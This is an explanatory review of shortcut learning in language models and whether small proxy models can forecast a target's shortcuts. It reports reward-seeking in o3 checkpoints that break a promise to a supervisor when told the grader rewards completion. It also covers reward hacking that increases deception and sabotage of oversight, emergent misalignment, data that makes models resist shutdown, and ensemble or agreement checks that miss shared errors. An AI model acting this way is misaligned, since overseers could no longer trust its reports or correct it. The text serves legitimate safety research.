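A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing the scoring process. A reward-seeking model instead bases its behaviour on what it has learned about the grader, the process that scores its responses. It may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

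Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style f, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the share of a copy's answers written in style f, the measure is

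R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f).

A large positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The styles, such as single or double quotation marks, were equally good.

The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. They described two opposing parties because a version with only one had failed. In one example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style required by an invented EU law, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps pointed to the correct party each time.

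They then tested checkpoints saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as RL continued. The gaps between other pairs of parties changed much less.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

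| o3 checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice of documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The new finding is that information about the grader could almost eliminate the behaviour, so the model's honesty had come to depend on what it had learned about its reward.

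This is strong evidence about one training run, but the two checkpoints share nearly all of their history, so they cannot show that separate runs converge. Evidence from other models is more mixed. Højmark and colleagues discuss reports that some Claude models also track their graders. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL.

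| Model | Developer | Finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | OpenAI | Behaviour changes with documents about the grader, increasingly so during RL | Use |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | A monitor of internal activity detects awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes | Encoding |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changes its behaviour and lowers its reward | Use |
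| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | The effect found in o3 does not appear | No replication |

Models from two developers therefore use information about the grader at least some of the time, but the failed replication in a third developer's model, Olmo 3, provides no evidence that RL with verifiable rewards must produce this tendency. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its training data, its RL and much else, so we can't tell from this result which difference matters.

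The base model may also affect how far reward-seeking develops. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same project, compares two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 points to 86. It rose far less in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to hack less thoroughly.

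Two reward-seeking models may act differently because each must predict what the grader will reward. OpenAI describes a model that may correctly recognise an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly predict that the grader rewards obedience. A second reward-seeking model that predicted correctly would refuse. Similarly, digit classifiers A and B both used colour but disagreed about blue digits.

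The motive may also vary. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward on the current task is one of several comparably plausible motives, and that their risks differ. A test that detects one of these motives in an older model may miss a similar one in a newer model.

### Why training might favour general strategies

RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. A common RL method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to describe how a behaviour spreads under GRPO.

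Let π be the share of responses that show a behaviour, and let L = log(π / (1 − π)) be its log-odds. Let g be the behaviour's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its average reward lies above that of the alternatives. In its simplest form, the equation for the spread of a favoured trait is

dL/dt = κηg,

where t counts batches of training and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose κηg is 0.05. A behaviour that starts in 1% of responses will reach 50% after about 92 batches. One that starts in 0.01% of responses will have reached only 1% by then, and will need about 184 batches to reach 50%. If the advantage doubles, both times halve.

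A behaviour's starting frequency plays much the same role here as availability does in image classifiers, and its advantage plays a role like that of predictivity. A common behaviour with a modest advantage can take over before a rare one with a larger advantage becomes common. In the report, the model's behaviour before RL predicted some of its later behaviour, but frequencies could change dramatically during training. Predictions that combined starting frequency with advantage were more accurate.

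If two companies pretrain on similar text and use similar graders, a given behaviour may have a similar starting frequency and earn similar rewards in both companies' models, so RL would tend to amplify the same behaviours. Chance matters more for rare behaviours, because training cannot reinforce a behaviour until it appears. A behaviour with a starting frequency of 0.01% has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 responses.

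Diverse training can discourage tricks that work in only one environment, but it may also encourage reward-seeking, which works in many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

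For example, suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts and needs 200 in any one environment to learn the trick particular to it. The model can learn every trick if the attempts are split evenly across ten environments, which gives 1,000 each, but none if they are split across 1,000 environments, which gives only ten each. But if the habit of working out what the grader checks carries over between environments, the model practises it in all 10,000 attempts either way.

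Varied training should also favour useful general skills, such as careful reasoning, for the same reason. The prediction about reward-seeking depends on whether the habit carries over and whether it raises the score more than doing the task well does. If both are true, varied training would remove many narrow shortcuts while strengthening reward-seeking, which is a broader one.

Separate training runs can produce different behaviour when the reward does not consistently favour anything. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small exploratory project, let Qwen3.5-2B choose its own reward after each answer, without giving it any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended up with noticeably different personalities, including one loyal to "the Party" and another that called its own answers complete and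 gave them full marks. The graders that companies use are much less arbitrary, so their models should behave more alike.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour far more widely than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

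In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers tested each set of incorrect advice with three seeds, and every set had a similar effect.

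They then repeated the experiment with RL on o3-mini, using graders that rewarded incorrect answers. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though a score gives it much less information than a written example does. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

To look for that representation, they applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, then strengthened each in turn to see whether it made the original model misaligned. Ten had a strong effect. One, which they describe as a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better, so the feature helped cause the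 misalignment.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues took a direction from the activations of one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and removed it from versions they had fine-tuned on other data. This greatly reduced misalignment in those versions too.

In both studies, the models that converged were fine-tuned from the same base. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned every version from one Qwen model, and Wang and colleagues searched for features in fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. The results show that different kinds of bad data can cause the same internal change in one model. They can't show that GPT-4o and Qwen represent misalignment in the same way. A direction found in one also can't simply be applied to the other, because their internal coordinates differ.

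Fine-tuning on harmful advice can make separately pretrained models broadly misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this behaviour in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A tester therefore has good reason to expect that the same fine-tuning could misalign a new model, even without knowing which internal features would cause it.

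The misalignment varies with the training. In OpenAI's RL experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, but ordinary fine-tuning showed no such difference. Reward hacking on real programming tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, without making it broadly malicious. Other work that Højmark and colleagues cite found wider misbehaviour after training on open reward hacking. By the OpenAI study's measures, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

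A model trained to give bad advice about cars can become malicious in general, even though the narrower rule of giving bad advice only about cars also fits the training examples. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn the narrow rule, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour in other areas. The broad rule fitted the harmful examples better for the same size of change to the weights, and it was less sensitive to random disturbance. This resembles simplicity bias in image classifiers.

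### Safety training that stays narrow

Training a model to behave well can have the opposite problem and generalize too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on situations like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. They had presumably learned something specific to the test situations, much as a classifier can learn the colour of its training digits rather than their shape.

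Other training generalized much better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why. This suggests that models can learn a more general rule from examples that convey the reasons for a behaviour, although the experiments covered only one developer's models.

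More recently, Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

How far good behaviour spreads may also depend on the model. OpenAI reported that RL on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on many other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects in models from other families. They suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement. If so, the difference may have little to do with how each model generalises.

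### Are these really shortcut features?

A shortcut feature is by definition a property of the input. Response length fits this definition exactly for a reward model, which takes the response as input, but less neatly for a language model, which produces the response. Sycophancy fits the definition for both models because the user's opinion appears in the prompt and helps predict which response will score well.

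Reward hacking on programming tasks is also close to the original idea of a shortcut. Passing the tests usually accompanies solving the problem, but impossible tasks separate the two, just as red eights separate colour from shape. The main difference is that a model that can act may create the misleading sign of success itself, whereas an image classifier can only exploit what is already in the picture.

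Calling reward-seeking a "shortcut" is mostly an analogy. Developers can discourage an ordinary shortcut by adding training examples in which it gives the wrong answer. They cannot do this for reward-seeking, because the reward defines the right answer during training, so a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on any example they add. The invented documents used on o3 come closest to a diagnostic set, but they change what the model has learned about the grader rather than break a correlation in its training data. Reward-seeking also doesn't depend on a fixed feature, since the clues to what the grader rewards may be different in every environment.

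Emergent misalignment fits the definition least well, because the fine-tuning directly rewards the harmful answers and the toxic persona is a feature of the model's internal activity, not of its input. It more closely resembles underspecified training, since the narrow rule and the broad one both fit the data and the model tends to learn the easier one. Experiments with coloured shapes make this outcome less surprising, but they don't show which behavioural rule will be easiest for a particular language model to learn.

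## Predicting a model's shortcuts before it is trained or released

Training a frontier model is very expensive, so developers would like to find its shortcuts on something cheaper first. The argument that they can do this with small proxy models has four premises:

1. A proxy and the target model learn the same shortcuts from the same data.
2. Tests on the proxy reveal the shortcuts it has learned.
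3. The proxy's training resembles the target's in every respect that affects which shortcuts a model learns.
4. The shortcuts that would do the most harm in the target are among those the two models share.

If all four are true, testers can list the target's most harmful shortcuts before anyone trains it.

If a shortcut is on the list of those found in the proxy model, the target model may learn it too, and if it is missing from the list, the target is less likely to learn it. The first inference is reliable if the target usually shares the proxy's shortcuts, while the second is justified only if the proxy usually shares the target's shortcuts. Either condition can hold without the other.

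In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show the difference. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed only in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a set if changing the detail could cut the probability it gave to the right answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. The table shows the results for 140 sets.

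| | Llama-3.1-8B sensitive | Llama-3.1-8B not sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B sensitive | 25 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B not sensitive | 7 | 63 |

If the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, they would share about 16 sets, so the overlap of 25 is some evidence that models from different developers react to the same irrelevant details. Using Qwen as a proxy for Llama would have identified 25 of Llama's 32 sensitive sets, but 45 of the 70 warnings would have been false alarms. Using Llama as a proxy for Qwen would have produced only 7 false alarms among 32 warnings, but it would have identified only 25 of Qwen's 70 sensitive sets.

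These sensitivities are milder than most shortcuts, because a model could be sensitive to a set and still answer all four questions correctly. The two models may also process the details differently. When Mishra and colleagues switched off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen, its sensitivity disappeared on 20 strongly affected sets, but the same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama.

### Screening the training data

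Testers can look for shortcuts in the data before they train any proxy. One old method is the partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each input, which should not be enough to determine the answer. If it beats chance, that part must contain a cue to the label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues applied this method to datasets in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, and their baseline saw only the second sentence. If the people who wrote the examples often created contradictions by adding "not", for instance, such a baseline could guess many labels without seeing the first sentence.

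A partial-input baseline shows that a cue is available in the data, but not that the target model will use it. It also misses any shortcut that depends on the whole input, such as the lexical overlap rule behind many of BERT's failures on HANS. A model has to compare both sentences to apply that rule, so a baseline that is given only one of them cannot detect it.

The method is also hard to apply to chatbot fine-tuning data, which often have no single label to predict. A newer alternative is to have a person or a language model read the data and predict how training on them will change a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, for example by making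 it resist shutdown. The datasets cover eight such behaviours.

In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. In practice, someone reading a dataset would also have to come up with the possible side effects themselves. Developers have missed such effects in real training data. For example, Ye and colleagues cite a dataset about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic reported after deploying the model.

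### Screening with small models

Developers already use small models to choose training data for large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change in the data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific articles, and measured each model's loss on six tests. A small model is a good guide to choosing data if the datasets that give it a low loss also give a large model a low loss.

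The largest model had 760 million parameters. Proxies with 57 million parameters took 1/175 as much computation to train, and their losses generally correlated strongly with the large model's. On some tests the correlation was strong even though the proxies' answers were no better than guesses. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the right answer, so it can improve before the right answer becomes the model's first choice.

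The smallest proxies, which took 370 times less computation, still predicted the large model's behavior well on four of the tests. Their predictions were worse on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Proxies matched the large model well on most individual questions in HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a passage, but less well on those in SQuAD.

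Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to estimate how much each training image influences a larger network's outputs. On ImageNet, estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller were nearly as good as those from the full-size network, but neither was very good. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.19 for the smallest proxies and 0.21 for the full-size network.

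This is good evidence that proxies can help developers choose between datasets, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. The ten datasets differed greatly, which makes a strong correlation easier to get than it would be among slight variations of one dataset. An average loss can also hide a shortcut. If 1% of the items in a test are conflict items, and the proxy fails all of them while the target gets them all right, their overall accuracies could differ by only one percentage point.

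Testers could avoid this problem by measuring loss on a diagnostic set. They would train proxy models with and without a suspected cue in the data, then repeat the comparison on a few larger models to see whether the cue affects them in the same way.

A proxy can also learn a different shortcut from the target because the two are trained differently. Khaddaj and colleagues followed standard practice and trained smaller models on less data, from 0.84 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the smallest proxies to about 15 billion for the largest model. Marty and colleagues found that networks with more data can abandon a simple shortcut and later adopt a more complicated one. A proxy trained on little text could therefore cause a false alarm about the simple shortcut and fail to reveal the complicated one.

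The datasets that Ye and colleagues discovered test more directly whether effects carry over between models. They searched using only a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but many of the side effects also appeared in models of other sizes and families. An unwanted effect in a small model is therefore a serious warning. It is less clear how reassuring the absence of an effect is, because the search could not find side effects that occur only in larger models.

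### Forecasting from the training objective

Some predictions can be made without a proxy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based theirs on the first task language models are trained to do, which is to predict the next word of internet text. Because this training teaches a model which text is likely, they predicted that it would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They also predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and that likely input would help less than a likely answer.

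The results for GPT-4 matched the predictions.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy when likely or common | Accuracy when unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Task | Translating into a common or rare version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encoding text in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. Likelihood fits the definition of a shortcut feature quite well here, because it helps predict the next word in training but cannot replace the rules of a cipher.

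A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with RL to reason before answering (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). o1-preview was much better than the older models overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. All six language models in the comparison did better when the answer was likely.

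The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1-preview sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Sometimes the difference was only in the amount of reasoning. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

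These results come from old models, so the effect sizes are poor evidence about current ones. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different task, where a language model had to compare two counts of letters. The model gave too much weight to the most recent letters when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it recounted them, using more tokens as the number of letters grew. So reasoning can compensate for a weakness that remains in a model's direct answers, and the weakness could reappear when a developer limits reasoning to save money.

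A forecast based on the training objective applies to every model pretrained to predict text, whatever its size or developer, but it identifies only a broad tendency. It cannot determine which of two rules a model will follow if both lead to equally likely text. It also has to account for later training, as McCoy and colleagues point out. By the same reasoning, models trained with RL would be expected to learn to seek reward.

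### Forecasting from fine-tuning data

Developers who plan to fine-tune a model already have that model, so they can use it as its own proxy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the effects of fine-tuning from the way the unmodified model represents the data. They run the model on the training examples, record its internal activity at the last token of each, and calculate the average, h. They then add this average to the model's activity, a, while it answers test questions:

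ã = a + αh,

where α sets the strength of the addition. If the data contain subtle traces of a preference for pandas, for instance, adding the average should make the model more likely to name pandas as its favourite animal.

The researchers tested this on datasets built to instil a preference without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect the preferences in the text. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

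| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom but far too low for Reagan. For New York City, the method predicted a rise, but the rate fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered that rate, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the fall. The method seems to capture some of what is distinctive about a dataset but not the general effects of training.

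Wang and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. It is unclear how a tester who did not know the outcome would choose α. The method took about seven and a half minutes for the panda data, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning. At this scale, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the model and test it, which is more reliable. The time saved would matter more for a large model or for many candidate datasets. With either method, testers can detect only the preferences they think to ask about.

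### Predicting from a model's internal activity

Testers can examine a trained model's internal activity before releasing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activity on ordinary inputs reveals which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones.

In one study, researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The diagnostic set had 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule, such as "))((".

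The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (including none), with 15 runs for each combination. Each model classified at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly. On the diagnostic set, the models formed three clusters. Those in one cluster accepted nearly every string, as the counting rule requires. Those in another rejected most strings, as the nesting rule requires, although only three models rejected all of them. A third, smaller cluster of 18 models accepted strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the others.

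The behaviour of these 18 models was surprising because their rule would have misclassified half of the invalid training strings, yet the models classified those strings correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, a model can have a shortcut that does not affect its behaviour on ordinary data.

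The rule a model preferred depended strongly on its depth and weight decay. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Two-layer models tended to prefer it, and three-layer models varied the most. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. A proxy with one layer fewer than its target could therefore prefer the opposite rule. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data sometimes shifted a model's score on the diagnostic set by more than 90 percentage points.

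To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where each attention head attended at the end of an ordinary string. Some heads distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Among two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule. Lacking such a head was less informative, since 32% of the models that followed the nesting rule did not have one.

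They then predicted the behaviour of models left out of the analysis. The table shows the chance that each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Similar settings already studied | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a relevant attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
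| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings predicted the rule better than internal activity did when testers had already studied models with similar settings, but internal activity was more useful for new settings. A tester whose target model is larger than any proxy is closer to the second case, although every model here was tiny.

Attention heads that predict a rule do not necessarily help to implement it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one kind of head followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Models with another kind followed it more, so the attention patterns that predicted the rule had been hindering it in those models. But this contrast appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their activity on the diagnostic strings. When they used activity on ordinary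 strings, as a real forecast would require, removing either pattern tended to make models follow the rule less.

They found a similar signal in 79 models that had learned to turn statements into questions. Of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary verb, 76% followed the hierarchical rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so predicting from the head is only slightly better than assuming that every model follows the rule.

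In both experiments, the researchers had to know the competing rules and measure how a population of models behaved on a diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues needed the same for their weight comparisons, which could separate some groups of BERT models early in fine-tuning. Testers of a frontier model will usually have neither a complete list of rules nor hundreds of similar models.

If testers suspect a specific shortcut, they can look for it more directly. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one linear probe to read the correct label from a layer and another to read the shortcut. If w_c and w_s are the weights of the two probes, the measure is

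|cos(w_c, w_s)|.

The similarity score is 0 if the two probes use unrelated directions in the model's activity and 1 if they use the same direction. Singh expects a shortcut to do the most harm when the directions are similar, because the model may then confuse the shortcut with the label.

Singh fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters on data with one of three shortcuts. The shortcut was present in 99% of the training examples, or agreed with the label in 99% of them. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, alongside the approximate value of the measure in the models' deeper layers.

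| Shortcut | Llama: drop in accuracy | Llama: measure | Gemma: drop in accuracy | Gemma: measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters mark negative reviews | 51 points | 0.27 | 39 points | 0.33 |
| A speaker's number marks the sentiment | 30 points | 0.09–0.15 | 15 points | 0.08–0.14 |
| Shared words suggest that one sentence implies another | 15 points | 0.10–0.15 | 14 points | 0.06–0.11 |

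The measure identifies capital letters as the most harmful shortcut in both models, but it does not separate the other two, the speaker's number and shared words. Singh treats the speaker's number as a cue that models encode but don't rely on much. Yet in Llama, the speaker's number caused twice as large a drop as shared words did, even though the measure was about the same for both.

Singh also added a penalty during training to keep the two directions apart. For both the capital-letter and shared-word shortcuts, accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 percentage points in both models. Identical gains in all four cases would be an unlikely coincidence, so other researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

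### How many proxies are enough?

Even a perfect test can miss a shortcut if none of the proxies happens to learn it. Suppose the runs are exchangeable, which means that the target could just as well have been any of the proxies, and that each run independently learns a given shortcut with probability p. The chance that all n proxies lack the shortcut is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten proxies all lack the shortcut, the 95% upper bound on p, the proportion of runs in which it occurs, is about 26%. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 proxies without the shortcut.

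Convergence affects how many shortcuts a few proxies can reveal. If every possible shortcut has a 50% chance of appearing in each run, five proxies will reveal 97% of them on average. If half instead have a 95% chance and half have a 5% chance, the average chance is still 50%, but five proxies will reveal only 61% on average, because they reveal nearly all the common shortcuts and only 23% of the rare ones.

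Missing the rare shortcuts matters less than it may seem, because the target is also unlikely to learn them. In the mixed case, five proxies will reveal 96% of the shortcuts that the target learns, almost the same as the 97% when every shortcut has a 50% chance of being learned. The warnings are also more reliable, because the target will learn 78% of the shortcuts found in the proxies, compared with half when every shortcut has a 50% chance.

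The danger is a rare shortcut that does great harm, since the calculation doesn't link how common a shortcut is to how harmful it is. A tester needs 59 proxy models to have a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut that appears in 5% of runs. A developer who trains many models will probably produce some with such a shortcut.

Runs are usually not exchangeable when the target model is larger than the proxies. In the parentheses experiment, none of the 90 one-layer models learned the nesting rule. If a tester treated them as exchangeable with deeper models, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a deeper model learns the rule would be 3.3%. But all 30 two-layer models trained with the strongest weight decay learned it. Running more seeds of the one-layer model would have lowered the bound without revealing the error. Testers need proxies of several sizes to find out whether the preferred rule changes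 with size.

### When agreement hides a shortcut

Shared shortcuts make it easier to predict one model's failures from another's, but they weaken any safety check that treats disagreement between models as a sign of error. When two models answer a question differently, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a fraction d of the questions, their average error rate is at least d/2. Calculating this bound requires no answer key, so it is useful on new data.

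The invented digit classifiers show that the check can miss errors that two models share. A uses colour and C uses shape, so they disagree on all 100 conflict items. Their average error rate must therefore be at least 50%, and it is exactly 50%. A and B are both wrong on every conflict item, but they never disagree, so the lower bound is 0%. D and E never fail on the same conflict item, so each failure shows up as a disagreement.

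In 2022, Baek and colleagues developed a more precise way to estimate accuracy from agreement. For many kinds of new data, plotting models' accuracy on that data against their ordinary accuracy gives nearly a straight line, after a suitable rescaling. They found that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. Testers can measure agreement without labels, so they can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data.

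The method works if agreement falls along with accuracy. If all the models share a shortcut, their accuracy can collapse while they continue to agree, and the estimate will be far too high. A and B agree as often on the conflict items as on ordinary digits, even though their accuracy falls from 100% to zero. This risk is greatest for the most widely shared shortcuts.

Ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, have the same weakness. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of learning a shortcut that gives the wrong answer to a certain kind of question, and models without it answer correctly. The table compares models that learn the shortcut independently with models that either all learn it or all avoid it.

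| | Independent | All the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one model's behaviour matches another's | 58% | 100% |
| Chance that the majority answer is wrong | 16% | 30% |
| Chance that all five are wrong, so nobody notices a disagreement | 0.2% | 30% |

Convergence on the same shortcuts helps testers who use one model to predict another, choose which diagnostic sets to build, or look for training data that would harm many models. A repair that works on a proxy is also more likely to be worth trying on the target. But convergence harms ensembles, accuracy estimates based on agreement, and language-model judges that share the errors of the models they evaluate. Developers should therefore screen for shortcuts with proxies trained as similarly to the target as possible, and check the target's answers with models whose data and training methods are as different as possible.
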